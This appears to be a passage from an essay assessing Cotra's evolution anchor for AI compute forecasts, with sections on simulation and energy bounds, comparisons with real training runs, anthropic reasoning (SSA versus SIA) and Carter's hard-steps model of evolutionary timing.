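In the evolution anchor, Cotra uses nematodes to stand in for our early ancestors, who were probably also tiny and numerous for most of the period. This is Cotra's answer to the objection that living nematodes are only distant cousins of ours, so activity in their nervous systems contributed nothing to the human brain.

This only partly answers the objection, because 10²¹ is the population of a whole group of animals, and our ancestors at any one time belonged to a single species. If a million species shared that population equally, for example, counting only the ancestral one would cut the total to 10³⁵ FLOP. But someone re-running evolution would not know in advance which species would have intelligent descendants. They would have to simulate many lineages that never produced intelligence, so the computation for a blind search should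 include those lineages.

Replacing the worms with insects wouldn't lower the figure much. At 10 FLOP/s each, Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁴ insect neurons would perform as much computation as Cotra's nematodes. The objection is more serious for someone who uses 10⁴¹ FLOP as a realistic guess at how much computation AI will require. An upper bound that counts irrelevant animals is looser but still valid, whereas a realistic guess is justified only if there is some reason to think that the animals' computation resembles the computation AI needs.

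### Selection for other things

Both totals include selection for disease resistance and other traits unrelated to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an engineer could leave this out, along with mutations that are always lethal. They expect the engineer could also use tests of problem-solving that get harder in small steps. Cotra adds that the number of worms in the soil depends on the food supply, and nobody chose it to make the search efficient. Survival is also a very noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can easily die in a flood.

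There are also better methods than mutation and selection. An animal's lifetime of neural activity affects the next generation's genes only slightly, through the number of offspring the animal leaves. After each batch of examples, the standard method of training neural networks calculates which direction to adjust every connection. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn therefore proposed cutting the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, according to Ahuja and Schmidt's review of the criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

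Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the savings together could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting 10⁴¹ FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶, which is far beyond any computer, while cutting it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which a home computer could perform in a few hours. The size of the savings is the largest uncertainty in the calculation, and counting worms or insects more carefully can't reduce it.

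Ahuja and Schmidt also describe an objection that could raise the estimate rather than lower it. Jennifer Lin thinks evolution searched a much larger space of designs than AI researchers do. Brains differ from the networks of 2020 in how signals loop back, how the wiring changes during life and how each cell updates its state. If intelligence depends on one of those differences, engineers might have to search for it as well, and Lin doesn't estimate how much computation that search would take.

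### The cost of a world

Both estimates include only the computation done by nervous systems, but a simulation of evolution would also have to compute the environment. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, illustrates the omission with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers had to simulate the board as well as the player. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a world with weather, food and predators might take a great deal.

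The computation needed to simulate the environment depends on how detailed the simulation has to be. Sempere's least demanding example is the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply this by evolutionary time and get about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Their corresponding figure for a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere is 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both totals are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP, but both simulations are much too crude to model what a worm senses when it touches an object.

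Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how detailed the simulated environment could be without adding much to the total computation. If the nervous systems take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would hardly change the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square meters, so each square meter would get about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A plot of ten meters by ten would get around 10¹², about as much as a good graphics card provides. That would be enough for detailed physics, and a simulation could use less computation by skipping places where nothing is happening.

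However, dividing the same budget among 10²¹ worms gives each one only 4,000 FLOP/s, less than its nervous system uses. A more generous 10¹¹ FLOP/s per worm would raise the evolution anchor to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The most extreme estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt found is 10⁶⁰ FLOP, for a simulation of individual atoms. It assumes only one FLOP per second for each atom, which is certainly too little.

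The reason to trust evolution as an upper bound is that it produced general intelligence in the real world. Cotra expects environments to take much less computation to run than the models that learn in them, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. They are probably right, but nobody has seen general intelligence evolve in a world as simple as Minecraft. Replacing the Earth with an environment that takes less computation requires a judgment about which details matter, so the estimate no longer rests only on what is known to have been enough.

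### A check against sunlight

We can also check these totals without counting animals, by using the Earth's energy supply. Ege Erdil, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt describe, started with the 4 × 10²⁴ joules that the Earth takes in from the Sun each year. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so any supply of energy can support only a limited amount of computation. Erdil then made rough deductions for the inefficiency of real physical systems and for sunlight that played no part in evolution, and arrived at 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

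Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human body. A person uses about 100 watts and, on Cotra's figure, their brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which gives about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Sunlight falling on rock and sea surely produces less computation per joule on average, so applying the human rate to all of it should give a safe maximum. They report an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a best guess of 1.8 × 10³⁷. Counting only the brain's energy use, rather than the whole body's, raises the upper bound to 6 × 10⁴⁰.

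There is probably an error in these results, which seem to confirm Cotra's figure and even to lower it slightly. A year of sunlight at 10¹³ FLOP per joule comes to 4 × 10³⁷ FLOP, which is close to their best guess, but a billion years of it would be 4 × 10⁴⁶. The calculation seems to have left out the number of years. Plants and other photosynthesizers store only about a thousandth of the sunlight, and almost all animals depend on that stored energy for food, so a better maximum would be around 4 × 10⁴³. Cotra's 10⁴¹ is well below this, so her total is physically possible, but the check gives no reason to reduce it.

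### Actual training runs

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known as of September 2026, which produced xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's worms would perform that much computation in 50 seconds. Evolution's total is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large as the training run's.

This comparison is somewhat uneven, because evolution's total includes every failed lineage, while Epoch AI counts only a model's final training run, not the experiments that preceded it. Including those experiments wouldn't close the gap. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. At 225 runs a month, the site would need nearly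 two trillion years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The raw gap also ignores improvements in algorithms. Cotra's anchors are measured in FLOP used with 2020 algorithms, and later algorithms get more from each operation. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 until Grok 4 came out in 2025, the model's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That leaves a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude and puts Grok 4 between Cotra's lifetime anchor and her short-horizon anchor.

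Computation is not a reliable guide to ability across such different processes. If it were, a model trained with less than a minute's worth of evolution's computation would be about as capable as the first animals with neurons. Cotra made this point in 2020 about AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, whose training took less than one second's worth. The mismatch is far greater now that models write working software and solve very hard mathematics problems. They don't yet match people at everything. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. But the remaining improvement is very unlikely to take a trillion times more computation.

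Some of this efficiency comes from training language models on text that people wrote, which means they start with the output of brains that evolution had already produced. Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution is a separate question. The training runs show that engineers can get many of the abilities they want with less computation than evolution used, but not that evolution itself could have used less.

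### The dispute over Cotra's forecast

Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI summarizes the result as an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. By 2026 many forecasters expected transformative AI much sooner, and they disagreed about where the calculation had gone wrong.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributed most of the forecast's error to its assumptions about algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 imply a halving about every eight months. Combined with growth in computing power, this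 meant that "effective" computation grew 10.7-fold a year, while her model and a later version by Tom Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold. Over six years, effective computation would grow about 2,000-fold at the assumed rate and 1.5 million-fold at the newer one. With the newer growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

On this account, the evolution anchor did little harm. Alexander reports that the forecast hardly changes if only the anchor for a brain-sized model with tasks of hours to days remains, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. (The review gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹, and 10⁴⁵ is Erdil's.)

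One critic replied that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the high and low errors tend to offset each other, but not when the quantity itself is irrelevant. A very high guess and a very low one can cancel out without either being reasonable. When the calculation turned out to be mostly about nematodes, the critic thought, Cotra should have concluded that it was meaningless and become more suspicious of the method behind the other anchors.

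The critic also disputed the diagnosis. Since 2024, AI companies have improved their models partly by letting them compute for longer before answering, which adds ability without a larger training run. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021 that new methods would make Cotra's extrapolation obsolete, and the critic counts longer computation before answering as one of them. Alexander considers it a smaller change than Yudkowsky had in mind.

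The critic is right that the evolution anchor is a poor estimate of the compute AI will need, since nothing in the worm calculation justifies putting 10% of the probability around 10⁴¹ FLOP. But the forecast now looks twenty years too late, and an anchor with so little weight could not have moved the median that far. The growth rates explain the delay much better. Alexander's corrected date of 2030 matches what people expected in 2026, but this supports his correction less than it appears to, because those expectations could also be wrong.

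### What an upper bound can forecast

If the computation evolution used was enough to produce human intelligence once, a project with that much computation and an equally suitable environment would have a good chance of doing it again, unless our planet was unusually lucky. This is a reason to doubt that no amount of computation would be enough. It sets no lower limit, because engineers may at any time find a method that needs less computation, so an upper bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP is equally compatible with human-level AI in 2030 and in 2080.

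It doesn't give a latest date either, unless someone also forecasts when that much computation will be available. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest training run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in the mid-2040s. But an H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 17,000 years. Chips will improve, but they would have to become thousands of times more efficient to make a run of that size possible, even if it used all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

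## Why our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily

An estimate of the effort evolution needed on Earth is useful to an engineer only if Earth was a fairly typical planet. The fact that intelligence evolved here is weak evidence that it was, because we would see this whether most planets with life produce human-level intelligence (Shulman and Bostrom's Non-hard Intelligence) or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does (Hard Intelligence). This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers evolved.

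Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. But we could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence, however hard it is to evolve, so our own existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily.

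Our existence may still have some value as evidence. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning about it, and they give opposite answers.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in your reference class, which could be all humans or all intelligent beings, for example. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favors hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. People usually combine SIA with SSA, and "SIA" here means the combination.

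Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this but can't see anyone else. Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under SSA, you start at 50% for heads, because everyone who exists is in a room whichever way the coin fell. A room number of ten or below was certain on heads and had a chance of 10/1,000 on tails, so

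P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101.

Under SIA, you favor tails by a hundred to one before you know your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who might be you. Learning that the number is low then favors heads by a hundred to one, as before, so the two factors cancel.

| Probability of heads | Before you learn the room number | After you learn it is 1 to 10 |
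|---|---:|---:|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

To make SIA more intuitive, Shulman imagines a radio show that calls one random phone number if a coin lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. Supporters of SIA think existing is like getting the call. An opponent can answer that the analogy fails because the people who aren't called still exist.

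### Applying the rules to evolution

Suppose you think the two scenarios are equally likely and apply SSA with all intelligent beings as the reference class. In both scenarios, every member of the class finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so you stay at 50%. This is like not yet knowing your room number. Learning other facts about Earth can be like learning the number. For example, if you thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets like ours have animals that echolocate, finding some here would make the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first.

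This result holds only if the universe is large enough that intelligence would probably evolve somewhere even under Hard Intelligence. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about 10²². If there were no other stars, and each had one planet with life, the chance of intelligence evolving anywhere under Hard Intelligence would be 10⁻⁹⁷⁸, and our existence would be strong evidence against it. For Hard Intelligence to remain plausible, the universe must be vastly larger than the part we can see. This is a reasonable assumption, since Neal notes that most cosmological theories of the time favored an infinite universe.

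Under SIA, the same starting point leads to near certainty of Non-hard Intelligence. In a universe of any given size, Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by that factor. Even if all the biological evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, the odds against it would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to one. Shulman and Bostrom write that a user of SIA should then happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

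However, SIA favors an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes a few billion years to evolve, over the easiest possible evolution. This is because the only observers who count are those who see what we see, including that we evolved about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually took a tenth as long, there would be more civilizations but perhaps fewer that arose as late as ours.

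We also see no sign of anyone else. If civilizations were common and tended to spread, one of them might have colonized the Earth before humans evolved. Neal models this with a probability p that someone exactly like you arises if nobody interferes. Whatever raises p also makes other civilizations more common. Let f be their tendency to spread or announce themselves, and let V measure how much opportunity they have had to reach us. The expected number that interfere is then fpV, and the chance that you exist and remember an empty sky is

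p × e^(−fpV).

Observers like you are most common when p = 1/(fV), where the expected number of interfering civilizations is one. If intelligence evolves more easily than that, such observers become rarer.

The limit is loose, because f is as uncertain as p. Shulman and Bostrom point out that SIA favors explanations of the empty sky in which civilizations are common but never spread, perhaps because interstellar travel is impossible or because they destroy themselves first. An initial confidence of 0.1% in such an explanation would be enough for SIA to favor it over the alternatives. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) uses the conflict between SIA and the silent sky to argue for another explanation, in which destructive "infections" limit the number of civilizations.

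Simulations further weaken the link between SIA and the claim that intelligence evolves easily. If a computer simulation of a brain can be conscious, a few advanced civilizations could create more observers like us than evolve on all planets combined. SIA would then require only that intelligence evolves often enough for such civilizations to claim most of the available resources. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

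### Presumption on both sides

Nick Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates, which they consider equally plausible. The universe is finite in both, but it contains a trillion trillion observers in the first and a trillion trillion trillion in the second. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. If the experiment favored the first theory, the philosopher should blame fraud or a broken instrument, since the chance of either is far greater than one in a trillion.

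Infinite universes make the problem worse. If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes you certain that you live in one. The argument that intelligence evolves easily is open to the same objection as the presumptuous philosopher's argument, because it draws a strong conclusion about biology without using biological evidence.

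The usual objection to SSA is that its results depend on the reference class, and nothing in the world determines which class is right. In the coin toss, if your class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA gives 1/2 instead of 100/101. In an example from Neal, you expect a trillion humans ever to live, and you wonder whether Jupiter has intelligent beings, who would number 10¹⁶. If the class is all intelligent beings, your being human cuts the odds that the Jupiter-beings exist by a factor of 10,000. If they aren't quite intelligent enough to belong to the class, the odds don't change. Neal objects that deciding where to draw that line has no connection to any belief about Jupiter.

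The choice of reference class matters even more for the evolution of intelligence. SSA favored neither scenario because the class contained only intelligent beings. Suppose instead that it contains every animal with a nervous system, and that simple animals are equally common in both scenarios. The share of animals able to think about the question is then about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller under Hard Intelligence, so finding yourself among them favors Non-hard Intelligence by that factor, as under SIA. The claim that our existence shows nothing about how easily intelligence evolves therefore depends on excluding simple animals such as worms. Excluding them is natural, since a worm can't wonder why it exists, but that reason doesn't come from SSA itself.

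Defenders of SIA reply that the alternatives have worse consequences. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, uses another of Bostrom's stories, in which Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and having a child will lead to billions of descendants. Under SSA, Adam should confidently expect the deer, because without it he would be one of the first two people out of billions, which is very unlikely. Under SIA, the higher initial probability given to large populations cancels this effect, and the deer is as unlikely as it seems. Bostrom accepts the conclusion about the deer because he thinks probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual positions. Adelstein finds it absurd that the chance of a future event should depend on what the event would lead to.

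SSA can also make a philosopher presumptuous. In Adelstein's example, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived, all much like us. A philosopher using SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because we would be very unlikely to have been born so late if so many people had lived before us.

Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, also defends the presumptuous philosopher. He thinks a simple theory may be worth accepting despite this result, though he dislikes how SIA handles infinite universes.

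Both defenders add that nobody should be certain of SIA. If you are 50% confident in SIA, otherwise use SSA with intelligent beings as the reference class, and began undecided between the scenarios, your confidence in Non-hard Intelligence rises to about 75%. It would be the same if the factor were 10⁹ or 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Your existence is then modest evidence, and its strength depends almost entirely on how much you trust SIA, which is disputed.

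### Using all the evidence

Neal proposes dropping both rules. Under his approach, you use everything you know, including every detail of your memories, and ask how likely each theory makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. You ignore the fact that this person is you. Almost any planet has only a minute chance of producing such a person, so a theory with a hundred times as many suitable planets makes that person's existence a hundred times as likely. This usually gives the same results as SIA but doesn't require choosing a reference class.

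Neal also argues that this preference is reasonable when two theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers fill it. Suppose a dozen plasma beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whether or not intelligence is common on planets, and the ones in our Sun discover us. They would have existed either way, so finding people on the nearest planet gives them ordinary evidence that such people are common. Once they have talked with us, we all know the same facts, and it would be strange for us to disagree. SSA can restore agreement by putting both kinds of being in one class, but then the plasma beings must start out believing that planet-dwellers are rare, merely because they aren't planet-dwellers themselves.

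This is a good reply to the presumptuous philosopher in the case of evolution, because Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ in how common observers are and are both compatible with a universe of the same size. Neal doesn't think it settles comparisons between universes of different sizes. It also works only if exact copies of you are unlikely. By Neal's rough estimate, the number of possible sets of human memories has about 30 billion digits. In a universe large enough to contain all of them many times over, someone with your memories would exist under either scenario, so the rule, taken literally, would favor neither. The extreme rarity of observers in Hard Intelligence already requires a universe with roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ living planets, and if the universe is infinite, Neal's rule no longer helps.

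Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think that Neal's rule is still presumptuous. In their example, someone starts with no idea, even to the nearest order of magnitude, how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet. Under Neal's rule, that person should conclude from their existence alone, with 99.9% confidence, that the chance is above one in a thousand.

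Their remedy is to add a random draw. Suppose there are M observers, and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like a particular person, Alice. The chance that Alice exists is about εM. If she exists, the chance that a random draw from all observers picks her is 1/M. The product is ε whether M is ten or ten trillion, so the number of observers drops out. If N planets could each produce observers with probability q, all that remains is a factor for the chance that at least one does:

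1 − (1 − q)^N.

This factor is close to zero when q is far below 1/N and close to one when q is far above it. Alice's existence therefore rules out only theories under which observers were unlikely to arise anywhere. Hard Intelligence is not such a theory if the universe is large enough.

Brewer and colleagues also argue that the reference class problem is only apparent, as long as the class is at least as broad as the question. This works for their example of someone born in Wales who wants to estimate the Welsh share of a population, but not for estimating what share of living planets produce intelligence. A class as broad as that question would include the living things on planets that never produced intelligence, and their calculation would then favor Non-hard Intelligence by roughly the same huge factor as SIA. They get the cautious answer by drawing only from conscious observers, which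 is the choice in dispute.

### Luck as a missing cost

If Earth was lucky, the amount of computation evolution used here underestimates the search required. Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers one planet's nervous systems. If only one Earth-like planet in a thousand produces human-level intelligence, someone re-running the process should expect to need about a thousand planets' worth of computation, or 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Under Hard Intelligence, the figure would be 10¹⁰⁴¹. The evolution anchor is the cautious upper bound it is supposed to be only if the chance of success was reasonably high.

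The correction can be smaller than the number of failed planets suggests, because a programmer could run one simulated planet for longer instead of starting many. Shulman and Bostrom note that the chance of completing n hard steps in a given time grows as the nth power of that time. Suppose one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds. If the obstacle is a single hard step, one long run is no more efficient than many short ones, and the search takes about 10⁶¹ FLOP. With two equally hard steps, a run 10¹⁰ times as long would probably succeed, using about 10⁵¹ FLOP. With five, the total falls to about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. If one step is much harder than the others, most of this reduction disappears.

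Luck in our history makes the programmer's task harder only if it occurred in the part that the programmer re-runs. The origin of life and the layout of the solar system may both have been freak events, but a programmer who starts with working simulated neurons doesn't have to repeat either. A rare feature of the first nervous systems that later allowed brains to grow would add to the difficulty if the programmer had to rediscover it.

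*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion of this problem, includes the objection that nobody knows how many planets had a chance to evolve intelligence. In an infinite universe the number could be arbitrarily large, and so could the correction for selection effects. SIA would remove most of this worry, since it favors theories on which few planets fail. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar argument about disasters that could have ended all life. Our survival means the historical record probably understates the rate of such disasters, but it is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects offset each other. Someone who rejects SIA can't use our existence in this way and needs other evidence that the luck involved in our evolution was limited.

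### Facts our existence did not guarantee

The selection effect guarantees that every step necessary for intelligence has already happened at least once among our ancestors. Useful evidence therefore has to come from facts that could have been different on a planet where people evolved.

The dates of the steps toward intelligence can be evidence about how easily it evolves. If intelligence had appeared in the first 1% of the time that Earth can support life, that would have been strong evidence that it evolves easily. It appeared about four-fifths of the way through, and the physicist Brandon Carter argued from this late arrival that intelligence is rare.

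Traits outside our own ancestry are also informative. Someone's ancestors had to evolve a capable brain before anyone could ask these questions, but octopuses and crows, which learn and use tools, did not also have to evolve one.

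## What the timing of evolutionary steps reveals

Carter's 1983 argument compares three lengths of time. The first is how long evolution took to produce a scientific civilization on Earth, which is a little over 4 billion years. The second is the habitable window, the period during which a planet can support life. Carter used the Sun's expected lifetime of about 10 billion years, but the Sun is slowly getting brighter, and later climate models give Earth only 5 or 6 billion years. The third, which nobody can estimate even roughly, is how long evolution would typically take to produce a civilization if a planet stayed habitable forever.

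The time civilization took to appear on Earth is surprisingly close to the length of the window in which Earth is habitable, since the rate at which the Sun burns its fuel has nothing to do with mutation and selection. If civilizations typically took much less time than the window, say 50 million years, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. It would be a coincidence if the typical time were about as long as the window, since it could have been anything from millions of years to trillions of trillions. The remaining possibility is that the typical time is far longer than the window. Then almost no planets produce a civilization in time, and the few that do tend to use up a large part of their window, as Earth did. Carter therefore concluded that civilizations are rare.

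The argument takes our existence for granted, as SSA does when the reference class contains only intelligent beings. Someone who accepts SIA already has a much stronger reason to think that intelligence evolves easily, and will give these dates little weight.

### Why hard steps spread out

Carter proposed that evolution took so long because it had to complete n hard steps in a fixed order, each with an expected wait longer than the window. Once a step becomes possible, it has the same small chance λ of happening each year.

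The probability density for step i taking a time tᵢ is λᵢe^(−λᵢtᵢ). Since λᵢ is tiny, the exponential stays close to 1 throughout the window, so all durations that fit are about equally likely. The density for any combination of durations is then just the product of the λs. To get the chance of finishing all n steps by time t, we multiply this product by the volume of all combinations that add up to less than t, which is tⁿ/n!:

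P(finished by t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ/n!

Among planets that complete all n steps within a window of length T, the λs cancel, and the share that finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, which is also the chance that n points placed at random on a line of length T all land before t. The individual steps on these planets are also distributed like n random points. On average they divide the window into n + 1 equal parts, so the mth step comes at mT/(n+1), and T/(n+1) is left after the last step. A step with an expected wait of 20 billion years and one with an expected wait of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years therefore take the same average time on planets where both occurred.

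*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trying random combinations. The locks have one to five dials, each with ten numbers.

| Dials | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

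Only about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take nearly their usual time. The two hardest locks each take about 15 minutes, even though one normally takes ten times as long as the other, so someone who heard only about the successes could not tell which of the two was harder.

### How many steps there could have been

We can still learn something about the number of hard steps from the time left over. Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation by Hanson that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. If the window opened 4.4 billion years ago, it is 5.5 billion years long and we arrived 80% of the way through, which gives 0.8⁷, or 0.21. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of steps. Its last column shows the chance that the gap between one step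 and the next is shorter than the time since our split from chimpanzees.

| Hard steps | Expected time left (million years) | Successful planets finishing as early as Earth | Chance that a given gap is under 6 million years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,750 | 80% | – |
| 2 | 1,830 | 64% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1,100 | 41% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 690 | 21% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 420 | 7% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 260 | 1% | 2.2% |
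| 100 | 54 | 0.00000002% | 10% |

Shulman and Bostrom take the 21% figure to suggest fewer than eight hard steps. That conclusion is too strong, because something that happens on a fifth of successful planets is not very surprising. At the usual 5% threshold, the model allows up to 13 hard steps, and the best fit is four. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how the estimates have grown. Carter began with one or two steps, when people thought the Earth would stay habitable for another 4 billion years. By 2008 he favored five or six.

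The model is much more useful for ruling out long series of lucky events. If intelligence had required a hundred hard steps, we would expect to be about 54 million years from the end of the window. The chance of having as much as 1.1 billion years left would be one in 5 billion. So if the model is right and extraordinary luck did produce human intelligence, the luck was concentrated in a few events.

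### The last six million years

If n hard steps occur in a window of length T, the chance that a given gap between consecutive steps is shorter than d is 1 − (1 − d/T)ⁿ, or about nd/T when d is small. Six million years, the time since the split from chimpanzees, is 0.11% of 5.5 billion, so the chance of a gap that short is roughly n × 0.1%. Two hard steps since the split would require one such gap. Three would require two in a row, and the chance of that is about one in 20,000 if there are seven hard steps in total. This is why Shulman and Bostrom say with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since the split.

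Hanson extends the limit of one step to the last hundred million years, but the evidence for this is weaker. With seven steps, 12% of gaps are shorter than a hundred million years. Hanson estimates that the typical gap is 300 million years, which would raise this share to about 28%.

If only one hard step has occurred since humans split from other apes, the gap between hard steps need not be short, because the previous one could have happened hundreds of millions of years earlier. We also shouldn't be surprised to find the last hard step in our recent past, since only easier changes had to follow it before someone could ask about it. The dates are therefore consistent with an expected wait of ten trillion years for the change that separated people from apes.

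This assumes that the last step had been possible for a long time before it happened. Perhaps it could have happened in many kinds of animal over the last 300 million years. But if it could only happen in an animal much like our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, the wait was about six million years. If the last step was hard, such a short wait is as unlikely for it as for any other hard step. With five hard steps in total, a wait of six million years is about 70 times as likely if the last step normally takes about that long as it is if the last step is hard. So the short wait is good evidence that the last step was easy, but only for people who think that nothing less advanced than an ape could have taken it.

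Hanson suggests that the last hard step may have been a potential for language that arose somewhere in our mammal ancestry and went unused until brains were large enough. In that case, there may have been no hard step since the split.

The same reasoning gives a rough limit on the number of hard steps since nervous systems appeared. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last has only just happened. The other four then fall at random points in the previous 4.4 billion years. There is a 57% chance that none of them fell in the last 585 million years and a 35% chance that exactly one did. A programmer who starts with working neurons would therefore probably have only one or two hard steps to repeat, including the last. Having fewer steps does not necessarily make the task easier, because one step can be as improbable as five together, and running a simulated planet for longer helps much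 less when there is only one.

### Luck that doesn't show in the dates

The model covers only steps that evolution can keep attempting. Hanson contrasts these with steps that have one chance to succeed, such as the formation of the right kind of solar system. A planet that passes such a step hasn't spent time on failed attempts, so the dates can't show how unlikely its success was.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a scenario in which some kind of nervous system evolves quickly on most planets with life, but only a very rare kind can develop into a human-level brain. Whichever kind evolves first takes over the available niches and keeps the others out. Human-level intelligence then never evolves on almost all of these planets, and on the few where it does, the timing of the evolutionary steps looks ordinary. If this happened on Earth, most of the difficulty of evolving intelligence could lie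 in getting the right kind of nervous system, even though that step looks quick and easy.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) found in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that dead ends and disasters can also make the hard steps come quickly. Suppose a step happens at a very low rate λ, while the chance of a permanent dead end is θ per year. The step counts only if it happens first, so its density at time t is proportional to λe^(−θt), and its average time on successful planets is about 1/θ. If dead ends usually occur within a million years, the step takes about a million years on successful planets, however hard it is.

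Catastrophes that undo earlier steps have a similar effect. In a simulation with six hard steps, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall let disasters wipe out any life that had not completed the third step. When disasters were frequent, the first three steps happened almost together, and the rest were spread out as though there had been only four steps. When complex life was more vulnerable than simple life, the steps came increasingly close together towards the present. Earth's history somewhat resembles this pattern, so the usual counts of hard steps may be too low.

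Shulman and Bostrom thought that lost steps made little difference at plausible rates of catastrophe, because longer histories also give evolution more chances to succeed. That is reasonable for a trait as widespread as neurons, which would survive almost any disaster, but less convincing for a trait found in only one hominin species, which disappears if the species dies out. If intelligence needed two very unlikely changes in such a lineage, the second had to happen before the lineage went extinct, so a gap of a million years between them would be normal. The limit of one hard step since the split from chimpanzees therefore assumes that the first change would have lasted, which can't be determined from the model.

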